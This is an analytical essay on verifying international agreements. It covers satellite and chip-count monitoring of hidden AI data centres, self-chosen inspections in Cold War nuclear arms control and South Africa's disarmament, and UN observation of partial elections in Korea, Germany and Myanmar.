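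Governments publish some of the evidence that outsiders use to monitor them. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which argues for tighter export limits, draws on thousands of procurement documents that the Chinese military released over three years. It concludes that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. The military can stop publishing these documents at any time. Spying, message interception and leaks by insiders are harder for a government to stop. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think national intelligence could cover every part of the problem without the other side's consent, but they call its effectiveness unclear. They rate satellite images lower, as a supplement to more robust methods.

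### How large a hidden facility could be

Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size a data centre stops looking like one.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning |

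They conclude that facilities nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and much harder to find below that. The figure is based on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Searching a whole country is harder than labelling a sample, because even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If a country had a million large buildings, a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads. However, intelligence agencies may well do better than open research.

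If a country actively conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They base their upper limit on the chip count. If analysts could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million chips, no hidden cluster could be larger than that. This is a weak limit, since a million H100s would match the largest data centres now known. It also assumes that the production total is complete and that the traced chips are still with their recorded owners.

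Whether a blind spot of this size matters depends on which training runs are banned. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If an H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, a reasonable rough figure, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. With 100,000 chips, 10²⁷ would take under ten months. Outside monitoring might therefore be good enough for the highest limit, provided nobody hides a very large site, but hopeless for the lowest. Monitoring will become less effective over time, because better training methods need fewer operations for the same result and newer chips fit more computing into 10 MW.

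The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the total computing power a country could divert, rather than the largest building it could hide. Its 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* imagines a deal between the United States and China. According to the project's supporting analysis, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with 80 per cent confidence, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the world has roughly 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

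These numbers are for a country that has agreed to audits. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips under a deal with inspectors on both sides and joint control of chip factories. Without a deal, the United States would have less information, so the missing share would presumably be larger. The project's team disagreed about the modelling and still considers it very uncertain.

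### What a known data centre is computing

Finding every data centre would not show what they are used for. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much. AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a given building is sometimes secret. These limits apply even in the United States, where permits are public and journalists can ask questions.

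Wasil and colleagues suggest that a good measurement of the energy reaching a data centre could give a reasonable estimate of how many operations it performs. But those operations could be training a new model, answering customers' questions with an old one or analysing intelligence for the army. Heat and electricity use look much the same in each case, so, as with the fermenter, a sharper camera does not reveal the purpose.

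Daley points out that indirect signs (power use, hiring, publications and chip deliveries), taken together, may suggest when a laboratory is developing a model. These signs are least reliable when a government controls what its laboratories publish, and they reveal little about what the finished model can do. A more efficient method may produce a dangerous system from a modest training run, and existing models can gain new abilities without further training by using more computation when they answer.

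Baker and colleagues make the same distinction between finding hidden data centres and accounting for what known ones do. The second task requires a verifier to identify the models, data and code in use. Their main technical proposals for it use security features in the chips, or devices attached to them that record network traffic and power use. A foreign government cannot install these remotely and needs the owner's permission, as it does for inspections inside data centres.

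## Countries that opened their own sites first

Governments have sometimes opened their own sites to inspection without being required to, and before any rival did. They hoped to show that they had nothing to hide, or to prompt the other side to do the same.

An offer of access is evidence of good faith only if a violator would be less likely to make it. This is the reasoning about Iraq's refusals turned around. Take again a prior probability of violation of 0.3, and suppose that half of all compliant governments would invite inspectors. If only one violator in twenty would dare to, an invitation lowers the probability of a violation to 0.04. If two violators in five would, because they expect to get through the visit unexposed, it falls only to 0.26. (These figures and the next are invented.)

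Whether a violator dares depends on what the visitors could find. He faces the same sum as a cheat in an inspected area, except that his gain, B, is now the benefit of being believed. If exposure would cost him L, bluffing pays as long as x, the chance that the visit exposes him, is small enough:

x < B / (B + L)

With B = 5 and L = 20, the threshold is 0.2, so a cheating host won't offer a visit that has a one-in-three chance of exposing him. He can still offer a tour of one empty building, where x is near zero. The host usually sets x by choosing what visitors can see, as does an AI company that invites outside evaluators. Even an honest host may refuse visits to protect other secrets.

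### Osgood's scheme

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood described the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoke the other's. He proposed reversing it with concessions that might draw matching ones, a method he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession and invites the other to respond in kind. It then carries out the concession on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything, and in a form the other side can check. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be riskier.

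Osgood was already promoting the idea at Harvard in 1961. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports that the steps under discussion included withdrawing from some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not mean to strike first. According to an essay from Harvard's Belfer Center, President Kennedy knew Osgood's book when he made his own overture to Moscow in 1963, and Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

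Small, safe steps are weak evidence of good faith because a government acting in bad faith can take them too. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study of one-sided initiatives, recommends nearly the opposite, that a state wanting its step reciprocated should choose one that requires sacrifice and is hard to reverse. Osgood's scheme partly overcomes the weakness of small steps because the evidence from them accumulates. If an honest government is twice as likely as a dishonest one to take any given step, one step lowers the probability of bad faith from 0.3 to 0.18, and four lower it to 0.03. That holds only if each step provides independent evidence. Four easy gestures of the same kind are little better evidence than one, which is a good reason for Osgood's rule that the steps should vary.

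### Johnson's offer of American nuclear plants

The draft NPT required only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Several of them complained that intrusive inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson replied that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He promised to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities, government and private, except those with direct national security significance. The offer covered more than 80 reactors.

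Turning the promise into an agreement took a decade. The IAEA's board approved the text in September 1976, and President Carter asked the Senate for its consent in February 1978 (Carter, *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*, 1978). The other four recognised nuclear powers eventually signed voluntary agreements too. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) describes the British agreement as about as broad as the American one and the other three as narrower.

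Very few inspections followed. Arms Control Wonk describes the use of safeguards in the nuclear powers over nearly half a century as "extremely limited", mainly because inspections cost money and revealed almost nothing useful. In the 1990s the IAEA calculated that covering all the civilian nuclear activities of these states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. A 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory study, which also included India, Pakistan and Israel, estimated that inspections would take 35,000 person-days a year at about 875 locations, when the IAEA was using 8,200 person-days for all its work. Under Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the agency until 2009, the IAEA added inspections in the nuclear powers only if they had a specific benefit or a member paid for them. The United States paid for some, including checks on the dilution of weapon-grade uranium and on material that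 its military no longer needed.

The offer was nearly worthless from the start as a test of American behaviour. The United States could lawfully build nuclear weapons in the plants that Johnson had excluded, so a clean report on a power station would have revealed nothing about the American arsenal. But Johnson was responding to a complaint about unequal burdens, and the scarcity of inspections matters more there, because American utilities accepted inspections in principle but hardly ever had to undergo them. The complaint persisted, with the NPT's members calling for wider safeguards in the nuclear powers in 2010 and a member of the IAEA's board raising the matter again in June 2013. Arms Control Wonk doubts that more inspections would win much goodwill, since most states without nuclear weapons care more about disarmament.

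### A test moratorium and a private seismic network

On 28 July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the new year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He renewed the halt several times and kept to it until the United States tested again in February 1987. Bidgood and Revill count more than 20 American tests during those 19 months.

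Reagan and many of his officials regarded Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests as propaganda. They remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had announced a halt in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Some believed that Moscow had rushed through its tests beforehand, while the United States was still developing a new generation of weapons. Gorbachev also announced the moratorium publicly the day after writing to Reagan. Jack Matlock, a former American ambassador in Moscow, thought Soviet governments did this when they expected no agreement. Reagan replied by inviting a Soviet team to measure an explosion at the Nevada test site. His reply was open to the same criticism, because his spokesman told reporters about it just before Gorbachev's announcement so that it would count as a counter-offer. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

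Better evidence of Soviet restraint would probably not have persuaded the United States to stop nuclear testing. Reagan concluded in December 1985 that the country would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security.

Verification was still the official objection to a nuclear test ban. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the project was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a moratorium or a ban. By 9 July American scientists were setting up the first station near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. NRDC's Thomas Cochran expected a Soviet team in Nevada by November, according to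 NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*.

*The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Soviet documents to show how the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got the project approved despite the military's hostility. It went ahead on the condition that the Americans would turn off their instruments if Soviet testing resumed. The stations could therefore help confirm that no tests were taking place at Semipalatinsk, but they would not record a Soviet nuclear explosion, which seismologists wanted for estimating the size of others. In September 1987 the scientists instead set off three large chemical explosions to measure how sensitive the stations were.

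The network also did not cover the other Soviet test area, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. On 1 August 1986, during the moratorium, a tremor occurred near the islands, where earthquakes are rare. Smith, in *Geosciences*, reports that recordings from the surrounding region could not show what it was, and that more distant stations later identified it as an earthquake. Without the evidence from those distant stations, the three instruments outside Semipalatinsk would have done little to reassure a suspicious government.

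Official cooperation came later, beginning in January 1988, when Soviet and American experts visited each other's test sites. That year the two governments also held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion on the other's territory. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped by reviving the subject. The evidence for this is thin, because Reagan had proposed exchange visits to the test sites in September 1984, ten months before Gorbachev's announcement. The joint experiment looks at least as much like a late Soviet acceptance of an American idea. There is stronger evidence that NRDC's project showed Moscow would tolerate foreigners with instruments near its main test site, which no earlier agreement had established.

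van der Vink and Paine, in a history of the official talks, accuse opponents of a test ban of exaggerating the uncertainties of seismic monitoring. Paine was not a neutral witness. He advised Senator Edward Kennedy on arms control, and in 1987 he joined the next of Velikhov's tours.

### The congressmen at Krasnoyarsk

Outside monitoring was enough to establish that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty. The treaty restricted where such a radar could stand and which way it could face, and both could be determined without a visit. Little doubt remained in Congress, where resolutions calling the radar a violation passed 93 to 2 in the Senate and 416 to 0 in the House in the first half of 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987).

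In early September the Soviet Academy of Sciences and senior officials nevertheless brought three Democratic congressmen to the site, with four staff members and two scientists. They spent about four hours there. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) describes their access as wide but not unlimited, covering several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter. The visitors took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete.

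The delegation found shoddy work on the radar, which was at least two years from completion. The walls lacked the reinforcement it would need to survive a nuclear attack and guide interceptors, so the visitors thought it unlikely ever to serve in a missile defence. They announced that the site did not violate the treaty "at this time". *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that they had wrongly taken an unfinished radar not to be "deployed", although the treaty expressly counted radars under construction. The visitors had good evidence about what the building could do, but its capability was not what violated the treaty.

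Their hosts repeated the official story that the radar tracked satellites, which officials in Moscow knew was false. In an internal note the previous December, Katayev (1986), an arms specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, had acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. A CIA report of June 1986, kept secret until 2000, had correctly concluded that it was an early-warning radar and that the Soviet Union had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. The visit made it harder for the Pentagon to present the site as the nerve centre of a missile defence.

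The State Department called the tour a small but welcome step, warned against drawing conclusions from a single visit, and kept demanding that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. In October Gorbachev offered to stop construction for a year, but Secretary of State George Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantlement. In a November memo, Soviet ministers advised that Moscow should keep pressing for concessions in return. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that the Soviet Union invited official American inspectors the following month to two other disputed radars, near Moscow and at Gomel. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who had signed the ministers' memo two years earlier, admitted the violation and said that the leadership had needed time to learn the truth.

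Hoffman counts the admission as one result of Velikhov's openness. It may have been, but satellite evidence, the votes in Congress and Shultz's refusal to bargain also put pressure on Moscow to make it, and all three addressed the actual violation.

### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa had six nuclear bombs and parts for a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990. By 6 September 1991 its technicians had melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation. A safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect ten days later, but South Africa's first declaration left out the weapons the uranium had come from.

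In September 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but it noticed that the figures for the enrichment plants did not add up. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a richer and a poorer stream but creates no uranium-235, so all that goes in must end up in the products, the waste or known losses. If some is missing, the operator may have hidden enriched uranium or simply kept poor records.

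On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. He had been under pressure from foreign suspicion and, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, from the African National Congress, which was preparing for South Africa's first all-race elections. His government then gave inspectors far more access than the safeguards agreement required. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) records that inspectors got into every facility they asked to see, including some not on the government's list. They visited bomb-assembly workshops, storage vaults, an explosives range and an abandoned coal mine that had held the first device. At a test site in the Kalahari desert, they watched workers fill two shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

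Most of the evidence came from written records. The team used many thousands of operating records from the pilot enrichment plant, including records of shutdowns and chemical losses, to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced. The estimate was consistent with the declared amount, and the gap in the uranium-235 balance shrank to what the team considered normal for old records. The team then traced the uranium from the civilian corporation to the arms company that built the bombs and back, and compared serial numbers on surviving components with the logbooks for each weapon.

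The check had holes. De Klerk had ordered the destruction of the programme's documents on 17 March, and his officials finished the day before his speech. Nobody had kept records of natural and depleted uranium sent to the weapons programme, or of the dismantling of the first device. The IAEA therefore worded its conclusions cautiously: its findings were "consistent with the declared scope" of the programme, and it had no indication of undeclared facilities. Even a small error could matter. The Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the stock at about 400 kilograms, and 6 per cent of that is 24 kilograms, close to the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. (The percentage is only an illustration, since the IAEA did not publish the size of the remaining gap.)

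The finding is still much stronger than the one from Krasnoyarsk. To hide a bomb, South Africa would have had to falsify years of records from two organisations, keeping them consistent with each other and with the physics of the plant, without knowing which sites the inspectors would choose. The government also gave the inspectors a standing invitation to return to any site linked with the programme, so the deception would have had to withstand any later visits.

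South Africa had no rival waiting to reciprocate. African governments were drafting a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of the continent, but they had begun in 1991, before the disclosure. The openness also had limits. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* notes that no international body verified the dismantlement of the country's chemical and biological weapons programmes.

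### Deep cuts without inspectors

The largest matching concessions of the period involved no access to sites. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered with cuts on 5 October. The following January, Bush announced further measures, and Boris Yeltsin, by then leading an independent Russia, responded the next day. These announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

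The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-92 were political promises without any verification. The nuclear security organisation NTI estimates that they took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service, the deepest reductions to date, but adds that compliance is hard to confirm. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Even the United States did not always destroy the weapons it withdrew. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* describes how Pentagon civilians insisted on storing many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles. The United States decided to retire them only in 2010.

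The Soviet government answered Bush in eight days because it wanted much the same thing. After the failed coup of August 1991, both governments worried about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. Reagan had no comparable reason to stop nuclear testing in 1985, and the foreign seismometers in Kazakhstan did not give him one. Access to sites was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the other side to reciprocate. The lack of verification in 1991 mattered later, when other governments wanted to know whether Russia had kept its promises.

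### Propaganda and the host's choice

Washington was right to suspect propaganda. In its *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), the CPSU Central Committee approved the seismic stations and ordered the Party's propaganda department to promote them, with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the sites. South Africa wanted credit too. But a host that wants good publicity can still provide good evidence, because the value of a visit depends on what it could have exposed.

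A more serious objection is that the host chooses what is inspected, and the four cases differ most on this point. Johnson excluded the American weapons plants in advance, and the Soviet military could have the seismometers turned off. At Krasnoyarsk, the hosts opened a building whose contents had no bearing on the charge against them. In South Africa, the inspectors could add sites of their own choosing and check the amount of uranium-235 across all the sites.

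It is also a mistake to assume that a closed site must hide a violation, as American officials later did over Iraq. In 1985 the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had two lasers able to attack satellites, and illustrated the claim with a drawing of the test range at Sary Shagan firing a beam into space. Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to see the site in February 1987, but the Central Committee refused after its staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. When Velikhov brought a group there in July 1989, the physicist Frank von Hippel called the place "really pitiful". He found lasers of a kind that Western factories could easily buy.

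A host can reduce the problem of selection by giving up some of its control beforehand. UNIDIR's *Verification Without a Treaty*, by Patton and Podvig (2025), calls this demonstrative verification: a state sets out to prove to an international audience that it is keeping a promise, although no treaty requires it to. The proof needs a detailed protocol and open data, and may need independent observers. If the state publishes the protocol in advance, critics can point out what it would miss, as somebody could have done before the congressmen's trip to Krasnoyarsk. Bidgood and Revill add that a government should first discuss its offer privately with the other side, and carry it out visibly even if nobody responds. Early talks would also show whether the other side's doubts are about the site on offer or a different one.

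## Elections observed in only one zone

In 1948 a United Nations commission had a mandate to observe an election throughout Korea, but the authorities in the north would not let it in. It observed the election in the south anyway, and the winners formed a government that claimed the whole country. Politicians used the commission's favourable report on the south to support that claim. People at the time often argued about three separate questions at once: whether the vote was fair where observers saw it, whom the result could bind, and whether going ahead hardened the division of the country.

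### A mandate for the whole country

When Japan surrendered in 1945, Soviet troops occupied Korea north of the 38th parallel and American troops occupied the south. A joint commission of the two powers deadlocked over a path to independence in September 1947, and the United States then took the matter to the UN General Assembly. On 14 November the Assembly called for elections by secret ballot by 31 March 1948. It also created the UN Temporary Commission on Korea, with nine member states and the right to travel, observe and consult throughout the country.

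The Soviet Union had opposed the plan from the start. It wanted both armies to leave at the beginning of 1948 and elected Koreans from both zones to take part in the UN debate. It also had a reason to dislike the Assembly's wish to represent each zone in proportion to its population, which would have given the south about two thirds of the seats.

The UN Temporary Commission on Korea's *First Part of the Report* (1948) describes its attempts to enter the north. Soon after arriving in Seoul in January 1948, the commission wrote to the American and Soviet military commanders to propose a courtesy call. The American general received the commission's chairman on 20 January. The Soviet general did not reply, and the Soviet authorities in Pyongyang would not accept the commission's letter. In New York, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko only referred the UN to the "negative attitude" his government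 had expressed during the autumn debate. The Assembly had named the Ukrainian Soviet republic as one of the commission's nine members, but it never took its seat.

This refusal was poor evidence about conditions in the north, because a government expecting to be outvoted two to one would have had reason to keep the commission out even if northerners could vote freely.

### The decision to go ahead

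The commission's members unanimously rejected handing back its mandate. Its Indian chairman, K. P. S. Menon, described two other possibilities. The commission could observe elections leading to a national government in the south alone, or it could observe elections held only to choose Korean representatives it could consult, while it kept trying to bring northern and southern leaders together. Most members feared that a separate southern government would bring neither independence for all of Korea nor the departure of the foreign armies. In February the commission asked for advice from the Interim Committee, where every UN member could sit between Assembly sessions, though the Soviet Union and its allies stayed away.

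The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Australia* (1948), a secret telegram of 9 February, shows that the United States had already decided that the commission should observe elections south of the parallel if it could not observe them elsewhere. Three days later, the American political adviser in Seoul assessed the delegates in *The Political Adviser in Korea (Jacobs) to the Secretary of State* (Jacobs, 1948). He praised the Chinese and Filipino delegates as helpful and described the Australian, S. H. Jackson, as "definitely anti-American". He offered to come to the UN himself unless Washington was certain that it could "control developments" there. His telegram is much better evidence of what American officials wanted than of Jackson's motives, since Jackson's job included asking whether the police would allow a free election, as he had been doing.

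On 26 February the Interim Committee advised the commission, by 31 votes to 2 with 11 abstentions, to carry out the programme "in such parts of Korea as are accessible". According to the UN General Assembly's *Reports of the Interim Committee of the General Assembly* (1948), supporters argued that the Assembly had known about the Soviet position when it passed its resolution, and that one power's refusal should not block it. They accepted that the elected body would not fully represent Korea and wanted it made clear that the body was provisional. The committee's chairman wrote in a letter that the body's members would be free to negotiate with groups that had not taken part in the election, and that he hoped they would win the cooperation of all Koreans.

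Australia and Canada cast the two votes against. The minority argued on legal grounds that the Assembly had created a commission for the whole of Korea, and that a committee which could only report and advise had no authority to change that. They argued on political grounds that forming a government in the south might provoke similar action in the north and so "perpetuate" the division. Some wanted a special session of the Assembly. One member proposed electing a southern advisory body with administrative functions that would avoid calling itself a national government.

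Before the commission had formally decided whether to take the advice, the American commander, General John Hodge, announced an election for 9 May and said the commission would observe it. He relied on a statement that members had agreed to at an informal meeting while Menon and the Canadian delegate were away. Canada protested, and the commission debated the matter for three days. Jackson reported that every party except the extreme right would boycott the election, which the Interim Committee had not known. Canada called the committee's advice unwise and unconstitutional.

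On 12 March the commission resolved to observe the vote in half the territory, provided that it first established that there was a free atmosphere. Of its nine intended members, four voted in favour (China, El Salvador, India and the Philippines) and two against (Australia and Canada). France and Syria abstained, although France had drafted the resolution and Syria had written the condition. Shaw reported the same count to the Australian government in *Shaw to Department of External Affairs* (1948).

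### Was the vote fair where observers saw it?

The condition about a free atmosphere gave the commission some influence over the Americans. The commission asked for changes to the electoral law, and the Americans accepted all but one. They refused to bar certain former officials of the Japanese regime from voting, replying that they could not check everybody's record. A new ordinance limited arrests without a warrant. On 31 March the military governor signed 3,140 pardons, which allowed the recipients to vote or stand for office. On 28 April, twelve days before the election, the commission decided by five votes to none, with three abstentions, that there was "a reasonable degree" of free atmosphere. In March it had asked for a free atmosphere without that qualification.

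Three observer teams toured the south during registration, and four more did so after candidates had registered. Nine teams visited several hundred polling places on polling day, 10 May. These must have been a small part of the total, since 7.8 million people were registered. The teams found the arrangements makeshift in places but the ballot largely secret, and some watched the count.

The usual turnout figure of about 95 per cent is correct but makes participation look higher than it was. The commission counted 7,837,504 registered voters, of whom 7,036,750 voted. Turnout was 95.2 per cent only if the 445,622 people registered in uncontested districts are excluded. Registration was also voluntary, and about one adult in five did not register.

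| The 7,036,750 voters as a share of | Per cent |
|---|---|
| People registered in contested districts | 95.2 |
| Everybody registered in the south | 89.8 |
| Estimated eligible adults in the south | 71.6 |
| Estimated eligible adults in all Korea | about 48 |

The commission put participation at 75 per cent of potential voters, apparently because it again left out the uncontested districts. The last row of the table assumes that the south had two thirds of the country's eligible adults, because it had roughly two thirds of the population. All the estimates of eligible adults come from population projections, so the decimals are less exact than they look. Of those who voted, 3.8 per cent cast blank or invalid ballots.

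Nobody can say how much of the abstention was a boycott. The observers could not make contact with the far left, which tried to stop the election. Kim Koo, a prominent nationalist of the right, and Kim Kiusic, a moderate, stayed out because they thought a separate election would make the division of the country permanent. In April both attended a conference of northern and southern leaders in Pyongyang. Moderates who shared their view told the observers so freely, which is some evidence of free speech. But every candidate favoured holding the election, so their followers could not vote to postpone it and could only stay away or spoil their ballots.

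The campaign was violent. The commission recorded 245 people killed and 559 wounded between 7 February and 9 May, and another 44 killed and 62 wounded on polling day. Other counts give around 600 deaths between March and May. Attackers burned registration offices and murdered people connected with the election, including two candidates. The commission blamed the far left for most of this violence, but it also received complaints about the police and right-wing youth groups.

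The commission's handling of those complaints is the weakest part of its report. People had complained, for example, that threats to take away rice ration cards had forced some voters to register. The commission answered that it had found no evidence of anybody losing a card, but a threat can work without being carried out. It also noted that the local election committees denied any unlawful pressure, but the committees were not neutral witnesses. It treated the high turnout as an endorsement of the election and the abstentions as proof that people had been free to stay away, so almost any turnout would have counted in the election's favour.

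An uprising, partly against the election, had begun on 3 April on Jeju, an island off the south coast. Observers flew there during registration but did not return on their second tour. Fewer than half the registered voters in two of the island's three districts voted, and the American authorities annulled the results there. Those two seats stayed empty until a new vote a year later. By then government forces were suppressing the uprising in a campaign that killed many thousands of islanders. The commission made no exception for Jeju in its general conclusion on the election.

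In most of the south, the observers had decent evidence that the vote was orderly and secret, and 942 candidates had registered for 200 seats. They had much less evidence about what had happened before voters reached the polling place, or how the result would have looked if the opponents of a separate election had stood.

### Whom could the result bind?

The commission spent more than twenty meetings on its conclusions. It called the result "a valid expression of the free will of the electorate" in the parts of Korea it had been able to reach, which were in the south and held, by its estimate, about two thirds of all Koreans. The commission also wrote that going ahead in the south alone had not changed its members' view that their main concern was Korea as a whole.

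The elected assembly met on 31 May with 198 members and left 100 more seats vacant for northerners. In June, Jackson (1948) reported in *Jackson to Department of External Affairs* that China, the Philippines and El Salvador now fully supported forming a national government from this assembly. Other members of the commission were waiting for instructions or, like France, adhering strictly to the General Assembly's decision. Jackson expected Syngman Rhee, the elected assembly's chairman, to get his way. The assembly adopted a constitution that defined the country's territory as the entire peninsula and elected Rhee president, and the government of the Republic of Korea took office on 15 August. In a message to the elected members, reprinted in the United Nations annexes to the commission's report, the Americans had said that the election put the future of Korea "into Korean hands".

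In July the State Department (1948) was drafting a statement that the new government was the "Govt of Korea" the Assembly had envisaged in 1947, and had already toned it down because other governments objected. Britain was among those in no hurry to recognise the new government, and a minister told the House of Commons on 20 September that it had not done so (Hansard, 1948).

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 195(III), *The problem of the independence of Korea*, on 12 December 1948 by 48 votes to 6, with one abstention. The resolution declares that a lawful government controls "that part of Korea where the Temporary Commission was able to observe and consult", that this government rests on a valid election in that part, and "that this is the only such Government in Korea".

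The meaning of the last clause depends on the word "such", which refers to a lawful government in control of the observed area and based on an election that the commission had watched there. No northern government could have met that description, because the commission had never been in the north. The clause is therefore true almost by definition, and it does not make Rhee's government the government of all Korea. The resolution did go further than the commission in one respect, changing "approximately two-thirds" of the people to "the great majority". Australia's Department of External Affairs (1949) told a diplomat in Tokyo that, by co-sponsoring the resolution, Australia had secured tighter terms of recognition than the United States first intended.

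Rhee's government and its supporters read the clause as if it didn't contain the word "such", which made theirs the only lawful government in Korea. The American announcement of 1 January 1949 quoted the clause in full and then extended "full recognition to the Government of the Republic of Korea" (Truman Library, 1949). Japan and South Korea were still working around the ambiguity in their 1965 treaty, which calls South Korea's government the only lawful one in Korea "as specified in" Resolution 195(III). Seoul could point to the words "only lawful", and Tokyo to the reference to the resolution.

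The narrow wording had a practical effect in October 1950, during the Korean War, when UN forces had crossed into the north and Rhee expected to govern the territory they took. A UN committee pointed out that the UN had recognised no government as having legal and effective control there, and asked the military command to administer the north for the time being. Chinese troops soon drove the UN forces back, which cut the arrangement short.

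The north also claimed to represent all of Korea. On 25 August 1948 it held its own election, with a single list of candidates, no neutral observers and an official turnout of 99.97 per cent. Its assembly had 572 seats, 360 of them for the south, and the organisers filled these southern seats, whereas Rhee's assembly had left its northern seats empty. They said that more than three quarters of southern voters had secretly taken part in choosing delegates, who then met north of the parallel to elect the southern members. Nobody could check this, and it is very hard to believe. The north proclaimed the Democratic People's Republic of Korea on 9 September.

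Governments mostly followed their alliances in deciding which Korean state to recognise. The Soviet Union recognised the north in October 1948, and Britain followed the United States in recognising the south in January 1949. A Soviet veto kept South Korea out of the UN that year, and neither state became a member until both joined in 1991. The commission's report gave the southern government a legal argument that the northern one lacked, but persuaded few governments to change sides.

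### The German commission that never started

In December 1951 the General Assembly tried something similar in Germany. It appointed a commission to find out whether conditions allowed free and secret elections throughout the country. Brazil, Iceland, the Netherlands, Pakistan and Poland were to serve on it, but Poland refused.

The Assembly asked for a simultaneous investigation of West Germany, both parts of Berlin and the Soviet zone. The West German government and the authorities in West Berlin agreed to cooperate when the commission visited in March 1952. The Soviet commander did not answer the commission's letters, and East Germany's leaders rejected the investigation as foreign interference in German affairs. The Soviet Union was proposing German reunification that spring, but wanted the four occupying powers, not the UN, to examine conditions for a vote.

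The commission reported that it could not carry out its task and adjourned indefinitely in August 1952, without certifying the west on its own. No all-German election followed until 1990. The commission faced an easier choice than the UN had in Korea, where the alternative to a southern election was continued American military rule. West Germany had had an elected parliament and a government since 1949, so nobody needed a UN report to create them. Western governments could also use the East's refusal to cooperate as evidence that Moscow's offer of free elections was not serious, so they lost little when the commission did not certify half of Germany.

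### Myanmar's election of 2025–26

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and has been fighting a civil war since. It held a general election in three rounds, on 28 December 2025 and 11 and 25 January 2026. There was no voting in about a fifth of the country's 330 townships, most of which were controlled by resistance forces or ethnic armies or had fighting under way. In some of the other townships, voting did not reach every ward and village.

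Measured by territory, this was wider coverage than in Korea, where observers saw nothing north of the parallel. The result was nonetheless far less credible, because of what happened in the places that did vote. The party that had won the previous election, in 2020, no longer legally existed, and its leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, was in detention. A law passed in 2025 threatened people who criticised or disrupted the election with prison. Official turnout was about 55 per cent, and the army's allied party won a large majority of the elected seats. (The constitution gives the army another quarter of parliament without a vote.)

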